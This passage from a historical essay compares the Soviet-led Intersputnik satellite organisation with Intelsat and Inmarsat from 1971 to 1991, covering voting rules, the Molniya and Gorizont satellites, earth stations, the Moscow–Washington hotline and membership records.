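Soviet negotiators were evidently willing to weight payments by use, though not votes, and the two organisations' financial rules were more alike than Soviet criticism of Intelsat might suggest. Intersputnik's Article 15 set contributions in proportion to each member's use of the channels, and members shared profits in proportion to their contributions. If the Soviet Union had accounted for 60 per cent of use, it would have provided 60 per cent of the capital and taken 60 per cent of the profit, but it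 would still have had one vote in nine. The same share of use in Intelsat could have given it 40 per cent of the Board's votes.

Leaving Intersputnik took longer than leaving Intelsat, where withdrawal took three months. Under Article 17, a member had to give at least a year's notice and then wait for the financial year to end. It would get back its contributions, less depreciation.

Under Article 21, the Intersputnik treaty would take effect once any six countries had ratified it. In theory, six of the Soviet Union's allies could have founded the organization without it, though they would have had no satellites. In practice, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia provided the last two of the six ratifications on 12 July 1972, after Bulgaria, Hungary, Mongolia and East Germany had ratified. Intelsat's new treaty could not have taken effect without the United States, because it needed the approval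 of two-thirds of the members, including members with two-thirds of the investment quotas, and the United States held more than half of the quotas.

### Six votes out of nine

A decision required six of the nine members' votes. Moscow had one vote, so it needed the support of five of its eight allies to pass a proposal and three to block one.

Intersputnik started with six members in July 1972, so four votes met the two-thirds requirement. Poland and Cuba ratified later that year, which raised the membership to eight and the requirement to six votes, since two-thirds of eight is 5.33. Romania, which would have been the ninth member, does not appear in the list of ratifications published with the treaty in 1973. Its membership would have left the requirement at six.

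The table compares Intelsat's first governing committee with the two boards created by the 1971 treaties. It assumes that Intelsat's board has twenty members, that the United States holds its maximum vote share, and that all nine signatories are members of Intersputnik.

| | Intelsat committee, 1964 | Intelsat Board, from 1973 | Intersputnik Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of the leading power | 61 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 1 of 9 |
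| Needed for an important decision | 73.5 votes | 66.7 votes from at least four governors, or any 17 governors | 6 members |
| Support the leading power had to find | 12.5 votes | 26.7 votes from at least three governors, or any 16 governors | 5 members |
| Could it block a decision alone? | Yes | No, if 17 governors agreed | No |

Intersputnik's rules gave the Soviet Union far less formal power than the United States had ever had in Intelsat. WAICO, an intergovernmental AI organisation based in Shanghai, adopted similar rules in 2026.

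### Soviet control of supply

CIA analysts expected Moscow to decide all the main questions anyway. In May 1972, two months before the treaty took effect, they predicted that Intersputnik's equality would prove "more apparent than real". The Soviet Union was the only member with communications satellites and the rockets to launch them. The organisation's seat was in Moscow, and the analysts expected a Soviet official to be elected director-general.

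The treaty supports their reasoning about satellites and rockets. If six of the allies had voted for a geostationary satellite against Soviet wishes, the decision would have been valid, but the Soviet Union could have submitted a written reservation and ignored the decision. The allies would then have needed money. Governments had to agree on the size of the common fund in a separate protocol, and only members that consented to an increase had to pay for it. The allies would also have needed a launch, and Article 6 required an agreement with the country that provided it. The Soviet Union could therefore have stopped the project at several points without winning a vote.

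The Soviet Union could also limit what the other members had to vote on. If it offered only channels on Molniya satellites, the Board could accept them or go without. Members could not lease satellites from an outside country, because Article 4 referred only to leases from members. This would have changed if another country with its own rockets had joined. China had launched its first satellite in 1970, but it was on such bad terms with the Soviet Union that it was unlikely to join.

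The Moscow headquarters probably mattered less. The Board elected the director-general by the same two-thirds majority it needed for other decisions, and the treaty called for staff from across the membership. But the staff would work in the Soviet capital, close to the ministries and factories they depended on, and Soviet law would apply there to anything the treaties did not cover. A Soviet director-general would also have drafted the plans and budgets and negotiated with Soviet suppliers on the members' behalf.

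### The case for equal votes

Even so, controlling the satellites did not give Moscow all the power of a voting majority. It could refuse to provide a service but could not make the Board adopt one. The Board also decided how to divide the channels among members, what standards earth stations had to meet and what users paid. The treaty fixed charges at the average world level, so Moscow could not simply use its monopoly to raise them. It might still have demanded a high price for leasing its satellites to the organisation, but the other members had to agree to that too. In Intelsat's early years, by contrast, the United States could pass ordinary decisions with its own votes alone.

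The written opt-out protected small members as well as the Soviet Union. A government could decline to pay for a larger system, or to take part in a particular project, without leaving the organisation. This might have appealed to Romania, which had refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia. No voting rule could stop the Soviet Union from putting pressure on its allies in other ways. But to get a decision through, it would have had to pressure at least five governments, in an organisation that it advertised as a partnership of equals.

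Equal votes would have mattered most if Intersputnik had attracted many countries from outside the Soviet bloc. Intelsat's founders had limited newcomers to 17 per cent of the votes in 1964, but the Soviet Union and its allies set no limit. The nine founders could pass decisions alone only while the organisation had no more than 13 members, because with 14 a decision would take ten votes. With 27 members a decision would take 18 votes, so the 18 newcomers could pass one even if every founder opposed it. They would still have needed Soviet rockets, but they could have set the charges, divided up the channels and chosen the director-general. The treaty gave Moscow no obvious way to keep them from joining.

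## The Intersputnik network in use, 1972–1990

Few countries accepted the invitation to join. By 1984 Intersputnik had 14 members, according to Downing. The five newcomers were Afghanistan, Laos, North Korea, South Yemen and Vietnam, all with communist governments. The nine founders could no longer pass a decision by themselves, but the newcomers were unlikely to oppose Moscow. The network grew more than the membership did. In 1972 it had one earth station outside the Soviet Union, in Mongolia. By 1984 it linked 13 countries, including two that had never joined, mainly through geostationary satellites.

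### Molniya satellites and the first earth stations

The Mongolian station, near Ulan Bator, was the first that the Soviet Union built abroad. CIA analysts noted in 1970 that construction began in April 1969, more than two years after the two governments had agreed on the station, but took only nine months. It was an ordinary Orbita station, so Mongolia could receive Moscow television but not transmit.

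Cuba waited longer. The Soviet Union promised it a station in about 1965 but put the promise in writing only in January 1970. The Cuban station was to transmit as well as receive, and to handle telephone and telegraph traffic. In 1970 the Soviet Union also promised stations to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. In May 1972 the CIA still had no evidence of construction in any of the three countries. Its analysts thought the builders might be waiting for tests of prototype stations with a new satellite, Molniya-2, which the Soviet Union had first launched in November 1971.

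Molniya-2 followed the same elongated orbit as Molniya-1 but used frequencies of 4 and 6 gigahertz, as Intelsat's satellites did. The wider band allowed many stations to use the satellite at once, and the satellite could carry television and telephone calls at the same time. On an international network built around Molniya-1, every television broadcast would have interrupted telephone calls. Molniya-3, in the same orbit, came into service in the mid-1970s.

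The Radio Research Institute in Moscow developed and supplied the earth stations, according to Timofeev's *Развитие спутниковых систем вещания* ("The Development of Satellite Broadcasting Systems", 2008). A typical station added a Soviet transmitter to receiving equipment from the Orbita network, and factories in Hungary and Czechoslovakia later made some of the parts. By the beginning of 1977, the Soviet Union had stations at Vladimir and Dubna, and East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Mongolia and Cuba also had stations. Downing's list for that date does not include Hungary, Romania or, seven years after the Soviet promise, Bulgaria.

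### The move to geostationary orbit

In 1969 the Soviet Union revealed plans for a geostationary satellite called Statsionar, with a probable launch date of December 1970. The only Soviet rocket able to put such a satellite into that orbit, the Proton, failed repeatedly in tests. A Proton first put a satellite into a 24-hour orbit in March 1974, according to the spaceflight site RussianSpaceWeb. The Raduga and Ekran series followed in 1975 and 1976, but they served Soviet military and civilian institutions. "Statsionar" became the name of a set of positions above the equator that several types of satellite could occupy.

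Intersputnik's geostationary service came with another series, Gorizont. The Soviet Union launched the first Gorizont satellite in December 1978, but it never became operational, according to Next Spaceflight's *Gorizont 3*. Three more followed quickly as the Moscow Olympics approached. The system entered service just before the Games opened in July 1980, almost ten years after the date first given for Statsionar.

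By 1984 Intersputnik was using three Gorizont satellites, over the Atlantic at 14° west, the Indian Ocean at 53° east and the western Pacific at 140° east. Together they covered every large inhabited area except central and western North America. This went well beyond the plan that CIA analysts had found in a Soviet technical journal in 1972. That plan called for one satellite over the Indian Ocean, with Cuba remaining on Molniya, and a second only if many more countries on different continents joined.

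The change mattered most to countries in the tropics. From Luanda, the capital of Angola, even a Molniya satellite due north of the city at the top of its orbit would have been only about 10 degrees above the horizon. The Atlantic Gorizont stayed about 57 degrees up all day. From Hanoi, a well-placed Molniya satellite could climb to about 40 degrees, but only for part of each orbit. The Pacific Gorizont stayed at about 44 degrees all day, so one nearly fixed dish was enough.

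Cuba gained less because Havana was near the edge of the Atlantic satellite's range, with the satellite about 11 degrees above the horizon. But Cuban engineers no longer had to swing a dish from one satellite to the next.

Each Gorizont satellite had eight transponders, two of them for television, and dishes as small as 2.5 metres could receive its broadcasts, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The older Orbita stations used 12-metre dishes. The smaller dishes made it much cheaper to receive Moscow television, but a country still needed a full station to send programmes or connect telephone calls.

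Intersputnik used part of the capacity on these satellites, which belonged to the Soviet Union and also relayed messages to ships and newspaper pages to distant printing works. *Prospects for Soviet Commercial Exploitation of Space Systems and Related Services* (CIA, 1983) put the life of a Soviet communications satellite at about two years, compared with six or seven for a Western one. The Soviet Union had to launch two or three Gorizonts a year to keep the service running.

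### What the network carried

In the early 1980s Intersputnik carried four to eight hours of television a day. It handled about 40 per cent of the transmissions of Intervision, through which East European broadcasters exchanged programmes. News editors offered one another items, mostly about a minute long, and discussed them in Russian over an audio link. About 5 per cent of the items came from countries such as Vietnam, Angola and Ethiopia.

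Downing reprints a typical day's schedule, as seen from Cuba. It began at one in the afternoon with news film in English from UPITN, a Western agency, and continued with news from member countries, a feed in Spanish from Czechoslovakia and entertainment from Budapest. An hour of test pattern followed, then the evening news from Moscow and three hours of East European entertainment, such as sport, dancing, music and films. The test pattern returned at nine, unless Cuba wanted the channel for its own use.

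The 1980 Olympics were the network's largest event. Soviet television sent 820 hours of coverage to more than thirty countries, much of it through Intersputnik. In Vietnam, Soviet technicians and their local assistants worked two shifts a day to finish an earth station that was not due until 1982. Afghanistan and Cuba made similar efforts.

Much less is known about telephone traffic. Downing considered it an important part of the system but found no account of it in Western or Eastern publications, and no circuit count has been found to compare with Intelsat's. Cuba also used the link to search scientific databases in Moscow.

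### Who paid

Under the treaty, the Soviet Union was to provide free channels until the end of 1973, after which members would lease them. The free period probably lasted much longer. Intersputnik's director-general, Vadim Belov, recalled in a 2016 interview, *За пятилетку до полувека* ("Five Years Short of Half a Century"), that the Soviet Union at first gave the organisation free capacity on several Gorizont satellites. The first Gorizont flew in December 1978, so if Belov is right, the Soviet Union was still giving capacity away at least five years after the free period was due to end. The other members paid for their own earth stations, which they built with Soviet technical help.

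Intersputnik began to move to a commercial footing in 1982. The founders set up a fund of one million transferable roubles that year, and at a meeting in Sofia in November the members accepted a protocol on the change. The Soviet bloc used the transferable rouble to settle its internal trade, and it could not be freely exchanged for dollars. At the official rate the fund was worth roughly $1.4 million, which was too little to buy a satellite and less than a twentieth of what the CIA had estimated for one successful Molniya-1 launch. Belov says that Intelsat's members, above all the United States, could afford to invest in their own satellites, whereas Intersputnik chose to lease.

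Leasing did not necessarily bring in cash. *Elektrosvyaz* (2020), a Russian telecommunications journal, contrasts Intersputnik's later plans to charge "live" money with the Soviet practice of settling on credit. The Soviet state also continued to pay for building, launching and replacing the satellites. Even if Intersputnik had published its revenue for these years, the figures would therefore be a poor guide to what the service cost.

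Users paid something before 1982. Downing gives the television charges for 1981 in gold francs, an accounting unit for international telecommunications. The first ten minutes cost 990 francs on Intersputnik and 2,500 on Intelsat, and each further minute cost 28.2 and 78. An hour-long programme therefore cost 2,400 francs on Intersputnik and 6,400 on Intelsat. Soviet satellite capacity may still have been free, because these charges may have been for the use of earth stations. *Intersputnik* (Zhukov and Veshchunov, 1994), a paper on the organisation's legal basis, explains that station owners set their own fees and that the Board set the charges for transponders.

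### New members and users

Soviet aid was probably the main attraction for the poorest members. Downing writes that countries tied to the Soviet bloc could receive equipment and programmes as gifts. When the Soviet Union built a station in Laos, a Laotian minister called the assistance a contribution to "socialist transformation". These countries could hardly have built such stations alone, and joining Intersputnik was a small part of their dependence on Moscow.

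The organisation also sought customers among friendly non-member governments. In 1983 CIA analysts named Algeria, Angola, Grenada, Iraq, Libya and Nicaragua as new users, although some were still planning to connect. Grenada's prime minister, Maurice Bishop, had announced in August 1982 that the Soviet Union would lend money for an earth station at 3 per cent interest. The United States invaded Grenada fourteen months later. Algeria had installed its station in 1979, mostly with Western equipment, which the CIA thought made it more compact and reliable.

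India received the most generous offer. When India's American-built satellite failed in 1982, the Soviet Union let India use a satellite in the Intersputnik system free for nearly a year. Downing notes some dispute over whether India had enough ground equipment ready to take full advantage of it.

Several reports in the early 1980s predicted that Intersputnik would gain members. One named Libya, Angola, Mozambique, Madagascar and Sri Lanka as future members, but none of them is among the 22 members that Zhukov and Veshchunov list for August 1994. Six of the 22 were former Soviet republics that had joined as new states. The only other countries to join in the ten years since Downing's count were Nicaragua and Syria.

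Governments could use the satellites without joining Intersputnik. Zhukov and Veshchunov say that by 1994 members and other users paid the same tariffs, and they name Madagascar as one of the users. Membership figures therefore understate Intersputnik's reach. They also understate the reach of Intelsat, which served many non-members too.

### The gap with Intelsat

Intersputnik remained far smaller than Intelsat. The most useful comparison is between 1972 and 1984, with some additional figures for Intersputnik alone.

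| | Intersputnik | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Members, 1972 | 9 | 83 |
| Members, 1984 | 14 | 108 |
| Members, 1994 | 22 | – |
| Satellites, 1972 | None in regular service | 7 |
| Satellites, 1984 | 3, all Soviet-owned | About 15 |
| Earth stations, 1972 | 1 outside the Soviet Union | More than 50 |
| Countries with earth stations, early 1977 | 6 | – |
| Countries served, 1983–84 | 13 | More than 120 |
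| Standard earth stations, 1994 | More than 40 | – |

The nine members in 1972 are the states that had signed the treaty, which was not yet in force when the CIA counted them. The figure of about 15 Intelsat satellites follows from Downing's remark that Intelsat had five times as many as Intersputnik. The CIA's count of countries served by Intelsat is lower than Downing's figure of nearly 170, perhaps because Downing's includes territories.

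Intelsat had about nine times as many members as Intersputnik in 1972 and just under eight times as many in 1984, although it added 25 members in those years while Intersputnik added five. The 13 countries using Intersputnik in 1984 included two non-members, Algeria and Iraq, but not Romania, North Korea or South Yemen, which were members but had no link yet.

### The CIA's forecast

In May 1972 the CIA predicted that Intersputnik would be "largely a regional system" for exchanging television programmes and strengthening the Warsaw Pact's military communications, with little chance of becoming a serious competitor to Intelsat. Its analysts had only one foreign station on which to base this forecast.

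They were right about television, as far as the published record shows. They were also right that Intersputnik would not catch up with Intelsat, although it did eventually try to compete. In 1983 the agency reported that Intersputnik had been marketing its services in the Third World since the late 1970s, offering cheap loans and probably lower charges. This marketing won a few customers but had no visible effect on Intelsat's growth.

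The prediction that Intersputnik would be regional was less accurate. The analysts doubted that the Soviet Union would soon add geostationary satellites, and they expected the Molniya orbit to confine the system to the northern hemisphere. They were right about the delay, but by 1984 the satellites covered most of the world. Intersputnik had members in Europe, Asia and the Caribbean and at least one user in Africa. Its limits were more political than geographical. A station in Brazil or Kenya could have used the Atlantic or Indian Ocean satellite, but neither country was a member or known user of Intersputnik.

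The CIA's forecast about earth stations was somewhat optimistic. The agency expected most, and perhaps all, of the nine members to have a working station by 1975. Six had one by early 1977.

The analysts' prediction that Soviet military commanders in Eastern Europe would get dedicated circuits is the hardest to check, and it remains unconfirmed. Neither Downing nor the CIA's 1983 report describes any such circuits on Intersputnik, but neither government would have publicized them. The Soviet armed forces also had other satellites, including Raduga, so they may not have needed Intersputnik's stations.

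In March 1976 the agency assessed the geostationary programme separately, in *The Soviet Statsionar Satellite Communications System*. The paper reportedly concluded that the Soviet Union was not building Statsionar to counter Intelsat, and that the system was at least five years behind Intelsat in capability. The first conclusion is compatible with the 1972 memorandum, which described Intersputnik as a counter to Intelsat, because Intersputnik was an organisation and Statsionar was a set of satellites. The Soviet Union needed geostationary satellites for its own television, telephone and military traffic, and would probably have built them even without Intersputnik.

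### Why Intersputnik stayed small

Belov says that Intersputnik never aimed at parity with Intelsat. He was speaking as head of the organisation 45 years after its founding and had reason to describe its original aims as modest, but the Soviet government did behave as though it had other priorities. CIA analysts wrote in 1970 that the Soviet government had shown little willingness to commit the resources that a real rival would need. They called Intersputnik a "paper tiger" but suggested it might still help Moscow keep its allies out of Intelsat or give it something to bargain with, neither of which required a large network.

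Even a more determined effort would have come late. When Gorizont entered service in 1980, Intelsat had offered global coverage for eleven years. Many governments had already paid millions of dollars for an Intelsat station, and using Intersputnik regularly would have meant buying a second station or giving up time on the first. Intersputnik's best prospects were countries that had no station yet, but by the 1980s few remained, and most of those had very little money.

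The Molniya orbit added to the delay because it left Moscow with little to offer countries south of the equator in the 1970s. But it cannot explain why only two countries, apart from the former Soviet republics, joined between 1984 and 1994, since Gorizont had removed the problem in 1980.

Low traffic was a more lasting problem. In 1972 CIA analysts found it hard to justify so many stations in Eastern Europe economically, because the countries there exchanged so few international calls. The hours of test pattern in the Cuban schedule suggest that the network still had spare capacity a decade later. Its small size also made it less likely to attract new traffic. In 1984 an Intersputnik station could reach 12 other countries, none in Western Europe or North America, so a ministry that wanted to connect calls to London or New York still needed Intelsat. Cuba and Algeria used both systems.

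It is harder to say how much the currency problem mattered. Members could not use the fund's transferable roubles to buy a satellite from an American or French company, so they were tied to Soviet suppliers and to satellites that wore out in two years. But this limited Intersputnik's purchases more than its sales. Moscow wanted customers who paid in hard currency, and the CIA listed such earnings among Moscow's reasons for selling space services. By 1994 Intersputnik was keeping its fund in dollars.

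Politics probably deterred more countries from joining Intersputnik than cost did, since in 1981 it charged less than half of Intelsat's rates for television. To join, a government had to declare that it shared the goals of an organisation based in Moscow. Governments outside the Soviet camp had little to gain from joining, because they could use the satellites anyway. In Western Europe, even showing programmes from the satellites could cause trouble. In 1982 a Dutch ministry telephoned a cable company half an hour before a public screening from a Gorizont satellite to warn it that the broadcast would be illegal, though the company suffered no penalty.

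Western broadcasters also showed little interest in the material. In 1981 Eurovision, Intervision's West European counterpart, took 8 per cent of the items that Intervision offered it, while Intervision took 85 per cent of Eurovision's. A Soviet broadcasting official blamed political prejudice, while Downing thought Western viewers would assume that the items were dull. In 1985, however, the American channel CNN signed a contract to relay Intersputnik television, which no major broadcaster had done regularly before.

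## Soviet use of Intelsat and membership of Inmarsat, 1971–1991

The two satellite systems were never completely separate. On 30 September 1971, less than seven weeks before it signed the Intersputnik treaty, the Soviet Union agreed with the United States to run the Moscow–Washington hotline through both Intelsat and Molniya satellites. It later used Intelsat for other traffic without joining. In 1979 it became a founding member of Inmarsat, an international organisation that provided satellite links for ships. It joined Intelsat in July 1991, five months before it dissolved.

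### The satellite hotline

The Washington–Moscow hotline opened in August 1963 as a teleprinter link and never carried speech. Its main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. The blogger Peter Koop writes in *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) that a Danish bulldozer operator and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. Negotiators at the SALT talks on nuclear weapons set up a working group to find something more reliable, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

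The group settled on two satellite circuits, one through Intelsat and one through Molniya. The *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, which FAS also reprints, sets out the technical terms. The Soviet Union would build an earth station on its territory for Intelsat's satellites, and the United States would build one for Molniya. Each government would pay for the stations on its own soil and for sending messages through its own side's satellites, so neither would pay the other.

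The Soviet station also needed Intelsat's permission to use Intelsat satellites. Under the annex, the American side would arrange this "through a governmental agency or other United States legal entity". CIA analysts noted that this wording let the Soviet Union use Intelsat without dealing formally with it. Moscow had denounced Intelsat for years as a tool of American business, and it could now say that its only agreement was with the American government.

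Neither government had to put much trust in the other's satellites, because operators enciphered each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. This method is unbreakable if used correctly. Each country made the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other capital. Two independent satellite systems were also more reliable than one, because if one failed, the other was still available, as was the old cable.

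When the two governments signed, the Soviet half of the plan depended on the Molniya-2 satellite, which first flew about eight weeks later. The United States built a new station at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for the Molniya circuit and used an existing commercial station at Etam, West Virginia, for the Intelsat circuit. On the Molniya circuit, operators had to switch from one of the four satellites to the next every four hours.

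On the Soviet side, the Molniya circuit ran through Vladimir, where Intersputnik also had a station. The Soviets had planned to use one Intelsat station, near Moscow, but added a second near Lvov, in western Ukraine, because of the severe winters.

The satellite circuits opened on 16 January 1978, more than six years after the agreement. According to Koop, the testing alone took four years. The two governments then closed the radio link and kept the cable as a backup.

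Most of the messages were tests. Washington sent one every even hour and Moscow one every odd hour, usually a poem, a short story or a passage about nature or art. Koop lists three crises in which the two governments used the link in its first five years on satellites: the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the threat of an invasion of Poland in 1981 and the Israeli invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* lists the same three but draws partly on Koop. The list may be incomplete, because under a 1985 American directive only the President could authorise officials to disclose any use of the link. Apparently neither side used it in November 1979, when a false alarm at the American air defence command indicated a full Soviet nuclear attack.

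In 1984 the two governments agreed to add fax machines. As part of that work the Soviet Union moved its circuit to a geostationary Gorizont satellite, so the operators at Fort Detrick no longer had to switch satellites every four hours.

### Soviet use without membership

The hotline gave the Soviet Union a reason to build an Intelsat station, but a single teleprinter link would leave some of the station's capacity unused. By May 1972 Soviet officials had asked whether they could use the spare capacity commercially, and what Intelsat's policy was on use by non-members. The CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had moved from open hostility towards Intelsat to wanting at least a limited accommodation with it. CIA analysts thought Intersputnik might also seek a formal arrangement with Intelsat, since Intersputnik's treaty provided for cooperation with other satellite organisations.

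Intelsat's rules made it easy to be a customer without being a member. Article V of its 1971 treaty, in the United Nations Treaty Series, set the same charge for every applicant for a given type of service. Members also had votes and earned a return on their investment, but both depended on how much they used the system. The Soviet Union had little international telephone traffic, so it probably gave up few votes and little return by remaining a customer.

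It is unclear how much the Soviet Union used Intelsat in the following years, but it became a regular enough customer to send observers to meetings. In January 1984 Vasiliy Shamshin, the Soviet minister of communications, invited Intelsat's director-general, Richard Colino, to visit. Relations between the superpowers were bad at the time. Two months earlier, according to Koop, the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 had made the Soviets think the United States was preparing for nuclear war.

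Colino and his deputy, Jose Luis Alegrett, went in March 1985 and discussed membership. *Soviet Space Cooperation*, an extract from a report printed for a US Senate committee in 1989, describes the terms. The Soviet Union could invest, expect a return and cast one vote in the Assembly of Parties, but it would have no quota of staff posts. American officials worried that it would gain access to Western technology, and Alegrett replied that Intelsat's existing rules would cover this. Joseph Pelton, then Intelsat's director of strategic policy, said that a draft agreement had gone to Moscow and membership was pending.

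The talks produced only a memorandum, which Intelsat and the Soviet Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications signed on 27 August 1985. Its purpose, Alegrett told reporters, was to "regularize in a more formal way" Soviet use of the system (Los Angeles Times, *Intelsat to Sell and Lease Space on Its System*). It restated the rights that a non-owner already had and set up contacts for expanding Soviet use. The CIA had therefore been roughly right in 1972, although the arrangement took thirteen years and involved a Soviet ministry instead of Intersputnik. Observers expected full membership to follow, but the Soviet Union had still not joined by April 1989.

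Intelsat's Board also accepted some members' use of Intersputnik. In September 1985 it endorsed requests from three members, Algeria, Iraq and Nicaragua, to use Intersputnik until 1990. Intelsat's treaty required members to consult it about separate international systems. At the same meeting the Board endorsed American reception of television from a Gorizont satellite.

### Countries in both organisations

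Neither treaty prevented a country from joining both organisations, and Vietnam did. South Vietnam ratified the Intelsat treaty in January 1973, two years before the communist North won the war. On 19 May 1978 the government of the reunited country told the United States, which kept the treaty's records, that it intended to remain a member of Intelsat. By 1984 Vietnam had also joined Intersputnik.

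The table shows when Intelsat's 1971 treaty took effect for countries that belonged to Intersputnik at some point between 1972 and 1994. The dates come from the Dutch government's treaty database. The table omits South Yemen because the database lists only "Yemen" and does not specify which of the two Yemeni states had signed. The table also omits the former Soviet republics that joined Intersputnik as new states.

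| Intersputnik member | Intelsat treaty in force |
|---|---|
| Nicaragua, Syria, Vietnam | February 1973 |
| Afghanistan | March 1973 |
| Romania | May 1990 |
| Soviet Union | July 1991 |
| Czechoslovakia | May 1992 |
| Poland | December 1993 |
| Hungary | January 1994 |
| Bulgaria | May 1996 |
| Mongolia | September 1997 |
| Cuba | October 2000 |
| North Korea | May 2001 |
| East Germany, Laos | Never |

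These dates contradict the 1989 Senate report, which named the Soviet Union, East Germany and North Korea as the only ITU members outside Intelsat. None of Intersputnik's nine founders had joined Intelsat by then.

The four countries that joined Intelsat in 1973 did so before they joined Intersputnik. In Afghanistan, Nicaragua and Vietnam, governments friendly to Moscow later came to power and kept their countries' Intelsat membership. Moscow evidently did not make its partners leave. Angola, which used Intersputnik without joining it, even joined Intelsat in 1977 under a Marxist government allied with the Soviet Union.

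Cuba, a founder of Intersputnik, used Intelsat's satellites but did not join Intelsat until 2000, and no East European founder joined while its communist government was in power. Romania joined first, less than five months after the overthrow of its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. The CIA had suggested in 1970 that Intersputnik might help Moscow keep its allies out of Intelsat. The dates fit that idea, but they also fit the simpler explanation that these countries had little international traffic and could use Intelsat as customers.

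The Soviet Union then deposited its accession to the Intelsat treaty on 16 May 1991, and the treaty took effect for it on 18 July. The record now lists the accession under the Russian Federation, which took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations that December. Votes on Intelsat's Board still depended on use of the system, so the Soviet Union joined under the kind of formula it had refused in 1964.

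By then China had been a member of Intelsat for fourteen years. Soviet officials had once complained that Intelsat's ITU rule shut out the People's Republic, but the People's Republic joined in August 1977, after the government on Taiwan withdrew in December 1976.

### Inmarsat's terms

The Soviet Union accepted weighted voting much earlier in Inmarsat. Governments concluded Inmarsat's founding treaty in London on 3 September 1976, at a conference under the UN's shipping agency, then called the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization. The Soviet delegate signed that day, subject to his government's acceptance, which came on 13 March 1979. The United States did not sign until February 1979. The treaty took effect on 16 July 1979, seven weeks before it would have lapsed for lack of support. Its text and signatures appear in the United Nations' *Convention on the International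 Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1979).

Inmarsat's structure was similar to the one Intelsat adopted in 1971. In the Assembly, every state had one vote. Ukraine and Byelorussia joined separately, so Moscow in effect had three. The Council, which ran the system, had 22 members: 18 from the largest investors or groups of investors, and four elected by the Assembly for geographical balance. Votes on the Council were weighted by investment. Substantive decisions needed the support of a majority of the representatives, who together had to hold at least two-thirds of the votes.

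No country could cast more than 25 per cent of the votes in Inmarsat unless it had offered its excess share to the other members and they had not taken it up. In the mid-1980s the United States had 23 per cent and the Soviet Union 14, according to Downing. Blocking a decision by weight of votes took just over a third, so the two could do it only together. The American share was about 1.6 times the Soviet one, whereas in Intelsat in 1964 it would have been 122 times as large if the Soviet Union had joined.

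The difference came mainly from how use was counted. Both organisations based investment on use, but Inmarsat counted half the charge for each call as use by the country under whose authority the ship sailed, and half as use by the country at the other end of the call. A $20 call from a Soviet freighter to Rotterdam counted as $10 of Soviet use and $10 of Dutch use, while a $20 call to Odessa counted entirely as Soviet use. This suited the Soviet Union, which had a large merchant fleet but few international telephone calls.

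Several other terms addressed Moscow's objections to Intelsat. Any state could join, whether or not it belonged to the ITU. A UN agency kept the treaty's records, and Russian was one of the official languages, whereas Intelsat's treaty was in English, French and Spanish. A member that planned a separate system had to notify Inmarsat, but Inmarsat's recommendations were explicitly not binding.

The Convention also could not take effect until countries with 95 per cent of the initial investment shares had joined, so in principle any country with more than 5 per cent could stop it by staying out. An annex seems to have weakened this veto by letting others take up a missing country's share. When Italy signed, it declared that it would regard any such purchase of its own share as illegal. Even so, the organisers had much more reason to satisfy the large shipping countries than the United States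 had had to satisfy Moscow in 1964.

Inmarsat shared some features that Moscow had disliked in Intelsat. COMSAT, the private company that Soviet propaganda had attacked, represented the United States. Inmarsat also began service on COMSAT's Marisat satellites, which COMSAT said served both the US Navy and commercial shipping. Inmarsat used only the commercial capacity, but the link with the American military resembled the one that had put off neutral countries in 1964.

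Membership also had commercial attractions. Inmarsat had to buy equipment and launches through open international bidding, and in 1983 the Soviet Union reportedly offered to launch an Inmarsat satellite on a Proton rocket for about $24 million, with a second launch at half price if the first failed. An American rocket cost about $28 million and a French one about $30 million. The Soviet Union also completed its first ground station for Inmarsat that year, at Odessa.

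### Why Moscow joined Inmarsat at the start

The Convention does not give the Soviet government's reasons, so we can only infer them from its terms and timing. Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s, probably helped. The hotline agreement came out of arms talks, and the London conference took place before relations collapsed at the end of the decade. But détente cannot be the whole explanation, because the Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat in the same years and did not.

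Cooperation at sea also outlasted détente. The Soviet Union stayed in Inmarsat after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. It also worked with the United States, Canada and France on COSPAS-SARSAT, a satellite system for finding ships and others in distress, which had helped save 200 lives by the end of July 1984.

Intelsat and Inmarsat had much the same institutions by the late 1970s, yet the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for two decades and signed up to Inmarsat on the first day. The most obvious difference was the size of the Soviet share, so the formula for setting shares explains more of the Soviet choice than the institutions do.

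The effect of the forum is harder to isolate. In 1964 American officials had shown Soviet delegates a nearly finished plan, whereas in London the Soviet Union took part in the conference that wrote the treaty and could argue for terms it liked. But an organisation that served ships would probably have counted ships' traffic wherever governments had negotiated its treaty. The forum may have mattered more for the other terms, such as open membership and the use of Russian.

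The Soviet Union also had less to protect in 1976 than in 1964, when it was about to launch its own communications satellites and hoped to share them with its allies. In 1976 it had not yet launched the Gorizont satellites that later relayed messages to ships, and joining Inmarsat did not stop it from launching them.

The Soviet Union's accession to Intelsat in 1991 complicates this explanation, because the forum and the basic formula were the same as before. Soviet politics, however, had changed far more than during détente. A large enough political change could therefore bring Moscow in on terms it had long refused. Without such a change, a better share and a place among the founders seem to have mattered most.

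### What still divided the systems

Common technical standards made the links between the two systems possible. The hotline agreement required both satellite circuits to meet the ITU's telephone standards, which each country already followed. The Soviet move to Intelsat's frequency bands also helped. Once Gorizont was in service, a station could in principle turn its dish from one system to the other, though it could not use both at once.

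Open access probably helped other countries more. Algeria, for example, could call Western Europe through Intelsat and exchange television with Eastern Europe through Intersputnik. Neither organisation made governments choose between the two, whereas the United States has more recently pressed states to choose one AI grouping.

As a customer, the Soviet Union had no vote on Intelsat's charges or the design of its satellites, and it relied on an organisation in which its main rival had the largest say. For the hotline, the two governments dealt with that risk by duplicating the links. They used satellites from both systems and five earth stations, and they kept the cable.

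## What ended Intelsat's monopoly and what became of Intersputnik, 1974–2026

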